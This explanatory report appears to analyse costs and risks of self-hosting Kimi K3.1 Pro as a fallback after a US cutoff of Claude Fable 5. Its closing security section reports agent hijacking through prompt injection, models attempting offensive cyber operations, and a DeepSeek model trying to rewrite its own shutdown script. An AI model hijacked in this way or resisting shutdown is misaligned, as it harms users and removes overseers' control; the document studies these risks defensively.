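K3 has a mixture-of-experts design and uses only 104 billion parameters for each token, according to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because the next token may need any of the other parameters. Moonshot trained the model for 4-bit precision and publishes it in that form, so users don't need to compress it further.

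The actual files are larger than the table suggests, at 1.56 TB, because some parts of the model stay at higher precision. The extra size rules out renting a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which have 1,536 GB of memory in total, about 25 GB too little. Eight B300s have 2,304 GB, which leaves roughly 740 GB of working memory, mainly for the conversations in progress. Spheron reports that K3.1 Pro has the same file size and runs on the same machine.

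Older chips can also run K3, but slowly. Hyperstack, another rental company, ran it on 32 H100s for $64 an hour. Spheron cites a similar set-up that produced 14 tokens, or about ten words, a second in total for four users. That may be fast enough for overnight jobs but not for an office.

### What it costs, compared with an API

Rental prices vary a great deal. Spheron offered eight B300s for $53.92 an hour on 12 November, but only on terms that let the owner take them back without notice. Each chip holds a different part of the model, so losing one stops the whole service. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the market price at $10.85 per chip on 28 November, or $86.80 an hour for eight. Over a month of 730 hours, that comes to:

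- $53.92 × 730 ≈ $39,000 on the interruptible terms
- $86.80 × 730 ≈ $63,000 at the market price

In Spheron's test, K3.1 Pro on eight B300s generated 2,073 tokens a second while serving 64 requests at once. Running continuously at that speed, it would generate about 5.4 billion tokens a month. The rent is the same regardless of use, so the cost per token depends almost entirely on how much of that capacity the user needs. The table assumes an API price of $15 per million output tokens, which is between the prices of the cheaper Chinese models and Claude Fable 5.

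| Output per month | Own copy, interruptible rental | Own copy, market price | API at the assumed price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million tokens | $394 per million | $634 per million | $15 per million |
| 1 billion tokens | $39 per million | $63 per million | $15 per million |
| 5.4 billion tokens (full use) | $7 per million | $12 per million | $15 per million |

The first row roughly matches a firm of 1,000 people who each use 5,000 output tokens per working day. The firm would pay $1,500 a month for the API or $63,000 a month for its own machine. At the market price, self-hosting becomes cheaper only above about 4.2 billion tokens a month, or 78% of the machine's full capacity. People working office hours cannot keep a machine that busy, though software agents running through the night might.

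The comparison is rough. It favours the API by leaving out charges for input and by assuming the machine serves 64 requests at once, when a better-tuned one could serve more. It favours self-hosting by leaving out engineers' pay and a second machine for breakdowns. The choice of API matters even more. Compared with Claude Fable 5, at $50 per million output tokens, a rented machine pays for itself at about 1.3 billion tokens a month. Compared with DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which cost $3.48 in June according to Gordon's *Anthropic’s Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (2026), it would not pay for itself even at full use.

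Some published figures make self-hosting look far cheaper. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on B300* gives a cost of $0.10 per million tokens, but that counts input as well as output tokens and comes from a coding test on a heavily used machine. It also assumes a rent of $2.26 per chip-hour. At the late November market price and the same speed, the cost would be about $0.50.

Most organisations that ran K3.1 Pro all the time would therefore be paying for independence or privacy. Keeping the files and renting a machine only for tests costs very little, but the organisation would then have to find eight chips on the day the API stops, when other customers will be looking too. Spheron saw the price of interruptible H100s double in one afternoon, even without a cutoff.

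Smaller models cost less to self-host permanently. vLLM's *Kimi K2.6* has instructions for running that one-trillion-parameter model on four B300s, which would halve the rent. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 runs on a computer with 16 GB of memory, so a firm that needs only summaries or translations may already own the hardware.

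## Running a model that no longer receives updates

A stored copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro will work as well in 2028 as it does now. But by then other people will have better models, much of what this one learned will be out of date, and attackers will have had two years to study it. If Moonshot stops publishing weights, whether by choice or because the Chinese government withholds a licence, users will have to deal with these problems without the developer's help.

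### What an update provides

K3.1 Pro is itself an update to K3. Moonshot made it by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and its successes shape its weights. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that this training covered hundreds of task domains. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports especially large gains in work that takes repeated coding, debugging and revision.

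New versions can also make the same work cheaper. Claude Opus 5, released in July, matches Fable 5 on many tasks at half the running cost, according to the newsletter issue *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse*. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match a frontier model's performance within a year of its release. Someone still running K3.1 Pro on eight B300s at the end of 2027 may be paying for work that a newer model could do on a desktop computer.

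Updates also add newer knowledge. A model that finished training in the summer of 2026 has no information about the chip rule that BIS issued in November, and may present the old rule as current.

Developers also use new versions to correct faults and resist new attacks. One such attack is prompt injection, in which text hidden in a web page or document gives the model instructions that its user never sees. An attack that works on one copy will generally work on every copy of the same weights, and the attacker can refine it privately on their own copy. After Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic deployed a new filter for all its customers within three weeks. The operator of a downloaded model has to learn of an attack and then write or obtain a filter.

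Some updates make a model less useful to certain users. Maier reports that Moonshot measured K3.1 Pro's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before publishing the weights. A team that tests its own company's defences might prefer the older K3 for that one task. K3.1 Pro also has its own licence, according to its download page (Moonshot AI, *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*).

### What others can maintain

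Moonshot does not control the software that runs its models. The download page gives instructions for two programs, Transformers and vLLM, which other organisations maintain. Those organisations can keep fixing security holes and supporting new chips for as long as enough people use the model.

Security fixes for inference software are becoming more urgent. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an experiment in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, read security fixes for Firefox that the developers had published but users had not yet received, and worked out how to exploit the flaws. It broke into six recent versions of Firefox without human help, for about $1,000 each, though the researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. Inference programs such as vLLM also publish their fixes, so an attacker could try the same method on them. An operator should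 therefore keep the original software in the archive but run a patched version, repeating the usual tests after each patch.

Retrieval makes up for much of a model's outdated knowledge. A program searches a collection of current documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt, so the model can use information it wasn't trained on. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, K3.1 Pro accepts up to a million tokens at once, enough for several long books. *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (Ovadia et al., 2023) tested small models on multiple-choice questions about events after their training. One of them, Mistral 7B, answered about 48% correctly without retrieval and about 88% with it.

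Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, did much worse in the same experiment, bringing Mistral 7B to about 59% at best. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman et al., 2024) found that models learn new facts slowly this way and then make more things up. Both studies used much older models, so the figures may not apply to K3.1 Pro. Still, the results support using retrieval for new facts and fine-tuning for things like a house style, a fixed output format or a narrow, repetitive task.

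Neither study tested whether further training can make an old model more capable in general. K3.1 Pro is good evidence that it can. By Raschka's measure, K3, released in late July, matched the level closed models had reached in late April. K3.1 Pro, released in early November, matched their level at the start of September. By further training the same base model, Moonshot made about 130 days' worth of frontier progress in about 100 days.

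An old base is therefore less of a limit than the cost of training it. A common method of full training needs about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the computer also stores the corrections to each parameter and their running averages:

2.8 × 10^12 parameters × 16 bytes ≈ 45 TB

That would fill 20 machines, each able to run K3.1 Pro on its own, and cost about $1.3 million a month at late November prices. Methods that train a small add-on need far less memory, but someone still has to prepare the tasks, pay for a great many attempts and grade them. A large company or a group of hosts could do this, but a typical user could not.

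### How far behind open models are

Even a newly published open model is usually some months behind the best closed one, and a frozen copy falls further behind over time. Epoch AI measures the gap on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale on which GPT-5 scores 150. It found that the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind (90% interval 7 to 11 points) from January to late May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

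To calculate the lag in months, Epoch took the best open model on each day and found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. It recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the benchmark results and treated the open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them, which is a generous test. When Epoch required the open model's actual score to be higher, the lag grew to six months.

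Six months is probably the better figure for planning. According to Epoch AI, the best closed score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

Other estimates range from two months to ten, partly because they measure the lag at different times. Raschka put K3.1 Pro's lag at 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and at 93 days on 3 December. A lag measured on release day leaves out the time that passes afterwards, whereas Epoch's daily average includes it. Release-day lags also vary between models, from 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B to 130 for DeepSeek R1 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo.

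The measured lag also depends on the choice of benchmarks. *How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on public ones but 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Epoch suggests that open-weight developers may tune their models more aggressively to public tests. It thinks its own estimate of the lag may be too low for this reason, and because closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models.

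*Reading today's open-closed performance gap* (Lambert, 2026) points out that a single average also hides differences between abilities. In cybersecurity, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had put the earlier GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, from February, on narrow tasks, but only Opus 4.5, from the previous November, on longer simulated attacks. AISI had estimated a gap of six to ten months for earlier open models, so the gap in cybersecurity may be narrowing.

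### How fast a frozen copy falls behind

Raschka puts K3.1 Pro level with Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model that scores 166 on the ECI according to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. The record is 174, set by Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. By this estimate, K3.1 Pro would be about 8 points behind, the same as Epoch's average gap for early 2026.

This estimate is rough because Raschka uses a different index, and indexes can disagree. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a third, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Yet Epoch gives Astra a 99% probability of being more capable than Fable 5.1.

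If the frontier keeps rising by 14 points a year and nobody improves the copy, its gap after *t* years is 8 + 14*t* points. The last column of the table lists a closed model that is behind Fable 5.2 by about the same amount today.

| Age of the copy | Gap in ECI points | A similar gap today |
|---|---|---|
| New | 8 | Fable 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Six months | 15 | Fable 5.2 and GPT-5.5 |
| One year | 22 | Fable 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
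| Two years | 36 | Fable 5.2 and GPT-4.5, from February 2025 |

K3 has fallen behind faster than this. It scored 157 in July, about 5 points below the record at the time. At the trend rate, it would have been 10 points behind by 9 November, but it was 17 points behind after Fable 5.2 came out.

Fable 5.2's score is at the upper edge of the range that Epoch's trend predicted for that week, and Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is just one data point. But GPT-6 Astra, the previous record holder, was also above the trend line. Between the releases of Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2, the record rose at about 27 points a year. At that pace, a copy of K3.1 Pro would be about 35 points behind after one year, rather than after two years as in the table. Five months is too short to establish a new trend, so users should plan for a gap of 22 to 35 points after a year.

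The gap in months can make an open model look closer to the frontier than it is, because a closed model released only days ago may be far ahead. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 points on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier. Fable 5 already had 60 points by then.

### Which work an old model can still do

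A model that no longer receives updates does not get worse at any task as newer models improve. The growing gap matters mostly when the work involves competing against an opponent rather than meeting a fixed standard.

Summarising reports, translating letters, sorting complaints and extracting figures from invoices all have fairly fixed standards. If K3.1 Pro does these tasks well enough today, it will do them well enough in 2028, provided that retrieval supplies any new facts. The same is true of routine work on a company's existing software. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek R1 in early 2025, but that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping. But if the paper is broadly right, a copy frozen in late 2026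 will stay useful for much longer than one frozen in early 2025, because it is already better than many paid tasks require.

In cybersecurity, how good a defender's model needs to be depends on the models attackers have. A bank that checks its code with a frozen model will keep finding the same kinds of flaw, while attackers with newer models find more. Fraud detection has the same problem. Companies whose competitors use AI for research or product design also fall behind, though more gradually.

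An old model also lacks abilities that newer models have recently gained. On Epoch AI's test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly, the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months. A company with a ten-month-old copy could still use it for the same work as before, but would miss a kind of work that had become practical for others.

### Who will publish the next weights

Users need a frozen copy only until another developer publishes a better model. Several developers could do that, but two of the best-known have become less open since 2025.

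Meta published the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025. A year later it offered Muse Spark, which scores about 20 ECI points higher, only as a service. Mark Zuckerberg had written in July 2025 that Meta would need to be careful about what it open-sourced, citing safety, but Meta also had a commercial reason to sell access to a model that had become competitive.

Alibaba's shift toward closed models is less clear. Its closed Qwen3-Max scored no higher on the ECI than an open Qwen3 model from two months earlier. The company also kept Qwen 3.6 Plus closed in 2026, but that summer the investor Tunguz listed Qwen 3.8, with 2.4 trillion parameters, among the open releases he expected soon. A model of that size would exceed the parameter threshold in China's draft export rules, so politics could also affect what Alibaba publishes.

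A commercial weakness of open release is that other companies can earn money from the model. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, a hosting company, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice what OpenAI's API handled at the end of March. A developer that sees hosts profiting from its weights at this scale may decide to close the next version, or to demand a contract from large hosts, as Moonshot did with K3.

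For now, users do not depend on any one Chinese laboratory. DeepSeek and Z.ai also publish strong models, and in August a new version of DeepSeek's V4 Pro scored 155, 2 points below K3. If Moonshot stopped publishing, users would therefore lose little, but a decision by the Chinese government could affect all three companies at once.

American companies would then be the main alternative, but most of them publish open models well below their best. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, which scores 141, two days before GPT-5, which scores 150. Google's open Gemma 4 scores 142, compared with 155 for its closed Gemini 3.1 Pro. Amazon's Ergo is much closer, about six months behind the frontier.

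If American open models keep arriving about 175 days behind the frontier, as Ergo did, one as good as K3.1 Pro should appear around late February 2027. Losing the Chinese supply would then set users back about three months of progress. That estimate is based on one release, from a company that has not promised another. It also holds only if American developers train their own base models, since many of their large releases earlier in the year were adaptations of Chinese ones.

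Europe's main supplier outside publicly funded projects is the French company Mistral, which is much further behind. Its Mistral Medium 3.5, from April 2026, scores 142.5, about the same as OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. A European user who wanted to avoid both American and Chinese models would do better to keep an old copy of K3.1 Pro. That copy would take more than a year and a half to fall as far behind the frontier as Mistral's model is today.

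## Preparing for a cutoff and testing the fallback

A fallback is the model and set-up that a user switches to when the first choice becomes unavailable. A stored copy of K3.1 Pro is one option, but many organisations can manage with something cheaper, such as an older model from the same provider. To find out whether it can, an organisation has to trace what it depends on, rank its tasks by how much harm losing each would cause, pick a fallback, negotiate its contracts and practise the switch.

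Switching models can take weeks of engineering, even though changing a model's name in a program takes a minute. *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (Marshall, 2026) reports an October survey of people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Of those whose companies had replaced the model in a working system within the past year, 70% said it took at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and only 13% said it took almost no effort.

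### Tracing dependencies

An organisation that uses a model also depends on several other companies, and on rules about its own staff and owners.

| Dependency | Who could cut it | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The developer or its government | Exact model names, and any setting that moves to the newest model automatically |
| Cloud company or other reseller | The reseller, the developer or either one's government | Whose terms apply, and in which region |
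| Software bought from others | The supplier or its model provider | Which models the software calls |
| Model hub | The hub or its government | Whether a checked local copy exists |
| Chips | The owner of rented machines, or a government that controls chip exports | Who owns the machines and where they are |
| Payment | A bank or card company | A second way to pay |
| Staff and owners | A provider or government that applies nationality or ownership rules | Where users work, whether any are foreign nationals, and the ultimate parent company |

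A list of employees by nationality can itself break privacy or employment law, so a company should take advice before making one.

Some dependencies are hard to find. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to check model aliases, routing rules and fallback settings, because a test system or an automatic rule may still point to a suspended model. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examines changes programmers made to public code on GitHub after OpenAI, Anthropic and Google shut down old models. In 94% of cases the model's name was in the program itself rather than in a settings file, and in 26% the programmer had to change three or more files. Searching the code for model names is therefore a good start, but it misses software bought from others. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, warns that a company can adapt an open model, rename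 it and build it into a product without disclosing its origin. A buyer therefore has to ask the supplier, preferably in writing, which model the product uses.

Providers also cut off users under their own rules. In June 2024 OpenAI gave developers in China about two weeks' notice that it would block API traffic from unsupported countries starting on 9 July. Microsoft said its own service for OpenAI's models had not changed for eligible Chinese customers, so some developers could keep using the models through Microsoft. In June 2026, by contrast, Anthropic and AWS both withdrew the two Claude models.

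In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban on Chinese customers to companies operating anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. A software firm in Singapore could lose access to Claude if a Chinese group bought it, even if its staff, customers and computers stayed the same.

Sanctions have had similar effects on software platforms. In July 2019 GitHub, the American site where programmers store and share code, restricted accounts in Iran, Syria and Crimea to comply with US sanctions. Users there lost access to their private code, and some complained that they had no chance to download it first. GitHub did not get a US licence to restore full service in Iran until January 2021.

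A user's own government can also restrict access. Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about four weeks. The authority ordered a block on DeepSeek's app in January 2025. Australia and Taiwan then banned DeepSeek from government devices. A ban on an app may not cover the same company's weights on a local machine, but a procurement rule may cover both.

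American users of Chinese models have reason to expect more restrictions. The House report compares the models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove, and notes that replacing a model can take months. In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models without permission. According to Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, the administration was all but certain to add Chinese technology companies to the Entity List, a list of organisations to which exports need a licence.

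Z.ai is already on that list. The listing restricts what others may send to Z.ai but does not by itself forbid anyone from running Z.ai's published weights. A company that sells to the US government should still ask its customer before choosing a Z.ai model as a fallback, because the customer might not accept it.

### Ranking work by the harm of losing it

For each use of a model, the organisation should estimate how much harm a day without it would cause, how long the work can wait and whether a weaker model would do. Ranking uses this way often gives a different order from ranking them by tokens used. A marketing department may use far more tokens than a hospital's system for sorting urgent referrals, but the marketing text can wait until next month.

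Legion LegalTech, which sued over the June order, has given the most detailed public account of harm to a customer. According to The Next Web, the company argued in its complaint that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and that it could not regain competitive ground lost during the suspension. Its programmers in Canada would have lost access even if Anthropic had kept the models available to Americans.

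The complaint probably overstates the damage. Legion had to show irreparable harm to get an urgent injunction, which gave its lawyers a strong reason to claim it. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, and Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. Unless Legion had built something that only Fable 5 could do, it lost whatever advantage Fable 5 had over Opus 4.8, not its whole product. Other companies can estimate their own losses the same way, by comparing the model they use with the best one they would still have.

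### What a fallback is worth

The expected yearly loss is the chance of a cutoff in a year, multiplied by its length in days and the loss per day. Suppose an insurer in Brazil would lose $20,000 a day if its claims system stopped. An 18-day outage, about as long as Fable 5's, would cost $360,000. Suppose also that a fallback costs $60,000 a year and would prevent 70% of the loss.

| Yearly chance of a cutoff | Expected yearly loss without a fallback | Expected loss prevented | Gain or loss after paying for the fallback |
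|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $7,200 | $5,040 | −$54,960 |
| 10% | $36,000 | $25,200 | −$34,800 |
| 30% | $108,000 | $75,600 | +$15,600 |

The fallback pays for itself above a chance of about 24%:

$60,000 ÷ (0.7 × $360,000) ≈ 0.24

Nobody knows the yearly chance well enough to say which row applies. If orders like the one in June arrived at a constant average rate, a single order in the four years since ChatGPT came out would give a 90% confidence interval of about 1% to 70% for that chance, which includes every row of the table. The rate is surely not constant, since it depends on who is in office, how alarming the newest models are and how well countries are getting along.

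The chance of a cutoff also varies between customers. An order against one new model does not affect a firm that uses last year's, while a company about to accept a Chinese majority owner can be nearly certain of losing Claude. Asking whether a firm's own chance is likely to be above the break-even point is therefore more useful than looking for a single figure for all customers.

The break-even chance also depends on the assumed length of the outage. In a very long cutoff, the insurer would lose money until it had built a replacement. If that took 30 days, the loss would be $600,000 and the break-even chance would fall to about 14%. Much of the preparation also helps when a provider retires a model, which happens far more often than a government order. If the insurer would spend half of the $60,000 on tests and spare contracts anyway, only the other $30,000 is a cost of preparing for a cutoff,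 and the break-even chance for an 18-day outage falls to about 12%.

A small fallback can be worth having even when a full one is not. If testing an older model cost $10,000 a year and prevented half the loss from an 18-day cutoff, it would pay for itself when the yearly chance of such a cutoff was above about 6%. A firm that an outage would bankrupt should be willing to pay more than its expected loss, as people do for fire insurance.

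### Choosing a fallback

The table compares the main options under different kinds of trouble. It assumes that the open-weight model's host and any computers the user rents are outside the United States and China.

| Event | Older model from the same American provider | Second American closed provider | Hosted Chinese open-weight model | Self-hosted copy of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US order against one new model | Works | Works | Works | Works |
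| US limits on several companies' new models | Probably works | May fail | Works | Works |
| American provider bars the customer's country or owner | Fails | May fail | Works | Works |
| China stops the release of new weights | Works | Works | Works, without newer versions | Works, without newer versions |
| User's government bans Chinese models | Works | Works | Fails | Fails |
| Many customers switch at once | Probably works | May be slow | May be slow | Works if the machine is already running |

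**An older model from the same provider** requires no new contract and little new engineering. It would have been enough for most Fable 5 customers in June. However, anything that closes the account also cuts off access to the older model.

**A second closed provider** comes closest to replacing the lost quality, and most large companies can set one up quickly. A second American provider protects well against a dispute between the government and one American company, but it offers little protection against a general policy towards foreigners, because the same government can restrict both providers. Four days after the June order, Gordon reported that Japan was suggesting it might turn to OpenAI to strengthen its cyber defences. Ten days later, OpenAI limited its new model to about 20 companies at the White House's request.

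For most organisations outside the United States, **a hosted open-weight model** is the best fallback for work that cannot wait. It costs little while idle, since most hosts charge by the token, and a customer can usually find another host for the same weights. The customer should check where the host is based and where its servers are, because the US government can still restrict access to a Chinese model on an American cloud.

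**Self-hosting** gives the most control and suits work that involves confidential data or would cause very high losses each day it stopped. Renting a machine to run K3.1 Pro for a month costs roughly as much as the insurer's fallback for a year, so renting makes sense mainly for organisations that would keep the machine busy anyway. Others can run a much smaller model for the few tasks that must continue.

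Using many models does not guarantee independence. *The AI World Keeps Shifting* (International Business Times, 2026) cites a report in which F5, a networking software company, states that organisations rely on seven AI models on average. If all seven came from two American companies, they would still be exposed to decisions by the US government. And if each model does a different job, none is a fallback for the others.

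Some candidate replacements will fail for reasons unrelated to quality. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) describe in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* how their company, Verint, replaced the model behind a customer-service system that handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint's internal checks ruled out many models because of bias, licences, hosting costs or where the data would go. No single model was both available in every region and able to process files, so the company chose two, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite. Such checks can take longer than the technical work, but an organisation can finish them before a cutoff.

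### What customers did in June 2026

Talk of switching was common after the June order. PYMNTS's *Trump AI Restrictions Spur Shift Toward Open-Source Models* (2026) summarised an Agence France-Presse report of a sharp change of mood among companies. The measured changes were smaller than the talk suggested, and some had begun before the order.

Vercel runs a gateway, software that passes customers' requests to models from many companies. Its *AI Gateway Production Index June 2026* (2026) reports that DeepSeek's share of tokens rose from under 1% to 17% in May, before the order, while Anthropic's share of spending rose from 61% to 65%. The *AI Gateway Production Index July 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share fell back to 61% in June. The order may partly explain that fall, but it only returned Anthropic to its April level. Gordon reported that the four most-used models on OpenRouter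 were also already Chinese in the week of the order.

Open-weight models gained more in July, when their share of spending on Vercel's gateway more than doubled to 8.6%. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume* attributes more than 90% of that growth to Moonshot and Z.ai. Both had just released much stronger models, so the timing fits a response to better products at least as well as one to the order. The figures cover only one gateway's customers, who are mostly software developers.

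Customers also did not clearly avoid Fable 5 once it returned. Two months after its release, it accounted for 11% of companies' spending on Anthropic, though its share had stopped growing, according to data from the payments company Ramp cited in Fortune's *Has corporate AI spend reached an inflection point* (2026). Fortune attributes the stall to customers being satisfied with cheaper models. In Marshall's October survey, 47% of respondents said their company had replaced a production model in the past year, but they were not asked why. None of this evidence can show whether companies were responding to fear of another cutoff or to price and quality, or how many set up a fallback without sending it any traffic.

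### Contract terms

No contract can oblige a provider to break the law, so contract terms are more useful for limiting the cost of a cutoff than for preventing one. Legion said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, yet it sued the government and not Anthropic. Standard terms often excuse a provider that stops a service because of a government order. A large customer can try to add these terms:

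- **Notice.** The provider tells the customer about any order affecting its access as soon as the law allows, and specifies which models, users and regions the order covers.
- **Refunds.** Payments and minimum-spending commitments stop on the day access stops, and the provider returns any prepaid balance. The customer can leave without a fee after a set number of days.
- **Older versions.** The provider keeps the previous model available for a fixed period, such as 12 months, and offers it at no more than the old price if the newer one is suspended.
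- **Records.** The customer can still download its prompts, logs and training examples after losing access to the model, which GitHub's users in Iran could not do with their private code.

Providers' promises of notice cover planned retirements. According to Kim, OpenAI promises at least six months for generally available models but as little as two weeks for previews, and Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Preview models are therefore a poor choice for important work. *Prompt Migration* (2025) recounts that the search company Tursio moved from a retiring OpenAI model to GPT-4.5-preview, and OpenAI then gave it three months' notice that it was retiring the replacement too.

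Longer notice seems to help customers migrate before a shutdown. Kim estimates that 89% of migrations away from retired Anthropic models, most of which had two to four months' notice, came after the shutdown date. For an OpenAI service with a year's notice, the figure was 13%. Part of the difference may be that customers had to rewrite their programs to leave the OpenAI service, which gave them more reason to plan. Small customers usually have to accept standard terms, but they can protect themselves by paying monthly, keeping prepaid balances low and storing their own records.

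### Rehearsing the switch

A rehearsal starts with a fixed set of real tasks and acceptable answers, which the organisation runs on its current model and on the fallback. Verint's procedure is a good template because it removes unsuitable models early:

1. List the models that have passed the legal, privacy and cost checks.
2. Drop any that cannot reliably produce the output format the software needs.
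3. Compare correct answers with those of the current model, and count how often each model declines to answer.
4. Drop models that are clearly less accurate or slower, or that decline much more often.
5. Check the style, adjusting the prompt if necessary and then repeating the accuracy test.
6. Choose the smallest set of models that covers every region and type of file.

OpenAI's two gpt-oss models failed at step 2 because they could not consistently produce the required XML, a structured text format. Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the engineers added examples to its prompt. To keep the work manageable, the engineers graded 146 answers by hand, used them to estimate an automatic grader's error rate, and accounted for that rate when comparing models. On their own test questions, Qwen3-32B's share of correct answers was about 10 percentage points higher than the old model's, with a 90%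 interval of 4 to 16 points.

Casey and colleagues also found that the old prompt worked surprisingly well on other models, and that neither manual nor automatic rewriting clearly improved it. But their system only answered questions from documents it was given, which is a fairly simple job. Programs that let a model use tools, or that rely on a fine-tuned model (one given extra training), are harder to move. In Kim's data, the median change added 6 lines of code for programs that only sent prompts, 63 for those using tools and 693 for those built on a fine-tuned model. A company that fine-tunes a closed model should keep its own copy of the training examples, because it will need them to train a replacement.

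The surrounding software can cause as much trouble as the model. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the file-storage company Box, told Marshall that differences between the programs that give a model its instructions and tools now affect results more than the choice among frontier models. Of the survey's respondents who had replaced a model, 45% said either that performance fell and they had to rework the application, or that they went back to the old model, which is not possible after a cutoff.

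Once the tests pass, the organisation should block its main provider for a few hours on an ordinary working day. It should record how long staff take to notice, who has the authority to switch, how much the answers worsen and how many requests the fallback can handle. The drill should include the people on duty at night, since Fable 5 became unavailable on a Friday evening.

A program can hide a model's failure from its users, as happened in about 8% of the genuine migrations that Kim's coders examined. One application for recognising dog breeds replied "Golden Retriever" to every picture. The program should raise an alarm when the model stops answering and mark any answer that comes from the fallback.

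A gateway can automate the switch. When Fable 5 returned with stricter filters, Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway* advised customers to list other models in order, so that the gateway would try the next one if Fable 5 refused a request. The same list could help in a cutoff, but only if someone has tested the models on it. Kim found that programs already using a gateway or similar layer were fixed after the shutdown about as often as the rest (70% against 72%). He concludes that such layers make the fix smaller, but in his data the median fix added more lines in programs with a layer (20) than in those without (8), perhaps because the programs with a layer were more complex. Greenberg Traurig warns that rerouting requests may break promises to customers or rules on where data can go, so a lawyer should approve the list beforehand.

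Many customers will be looking for a replacement on the same day. In the week after Anthropic retired some of its older models, Kim counted 25 times the usual number of fixes. A customer whose work cannot wait should ask its fallback provider to reserve capacity and send it a small share of real requests all year. These requests keep the account active and reveal problems that a yearly drill would miss.

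### Security of the replacement

A fallback model can pass every accuracy test and still be less safe than the model it replaces. The best official evidence on a recent Chinese model is *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by CAISI, the US government's testing centre. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, as a self-hosting customer would.

In one set of tests, CAISI measured agent hijacking, in which prompt injection makes a model carry out an attacker's task. It planted the attacks in emails, calendar entries and documents. None of its 31 publicly known attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. An automated system that kept refining its attacks needed more attempts against GLM-5.2 than against other open-weight models, but fewer than against American closed models. DeepSeek's models did worse than leading American ones in an earlier CAISI evaluation, so it would be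 a mistake to treat all Chinese models alike.

CAISI also tested whether GLM-5.2 would help someone cause harm. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but none of 10 longer tasks that involved building an exploit. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3's safeguards likewise did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. The model completed a simulated attack on a weakly defended company network in one of ten attempts.

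How much these results matter depends on how the model is used. An insurer whose staff use it to summarise claims has little to fear from a model that will write exploits, but should worry about hijacking, because claimants send in the documents the model reads. A company that offers a chatbot to the public has to consider both risks. Both companies can reduce the risk by giving the model few permissions and requiring a person to approve payments or outgoing messages. The public chatbot also needs its own filters.

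CAISI tested the American models with their providers' filters switched on and GLM-5.2 as bare weights, with no filters. That comparison is fair for a customer who would move from a closed API to a self-hosted copy, but a hosting company may add filters that change the result. In a Concordia AI test reported in ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40% of the time without the provider's filters and 12% of the time with them. An organisation should therefore test its fallback exactly as it would run it, including any filters that it or its host adds.

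Official tests are also used to argue for restricting Chinese models. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI* proposes American standards for risks such as hijacking and hidden backdoors, and predicts that no Chinese model would come close to passing. GLM-5.2's results on hijacking suggest that this prediction is too broad, though its record on dangerous requests supports it. If such standards became binding on government suppliers or banks, an American company could be barred from using its fallback model even if it had already downloaded the weights.

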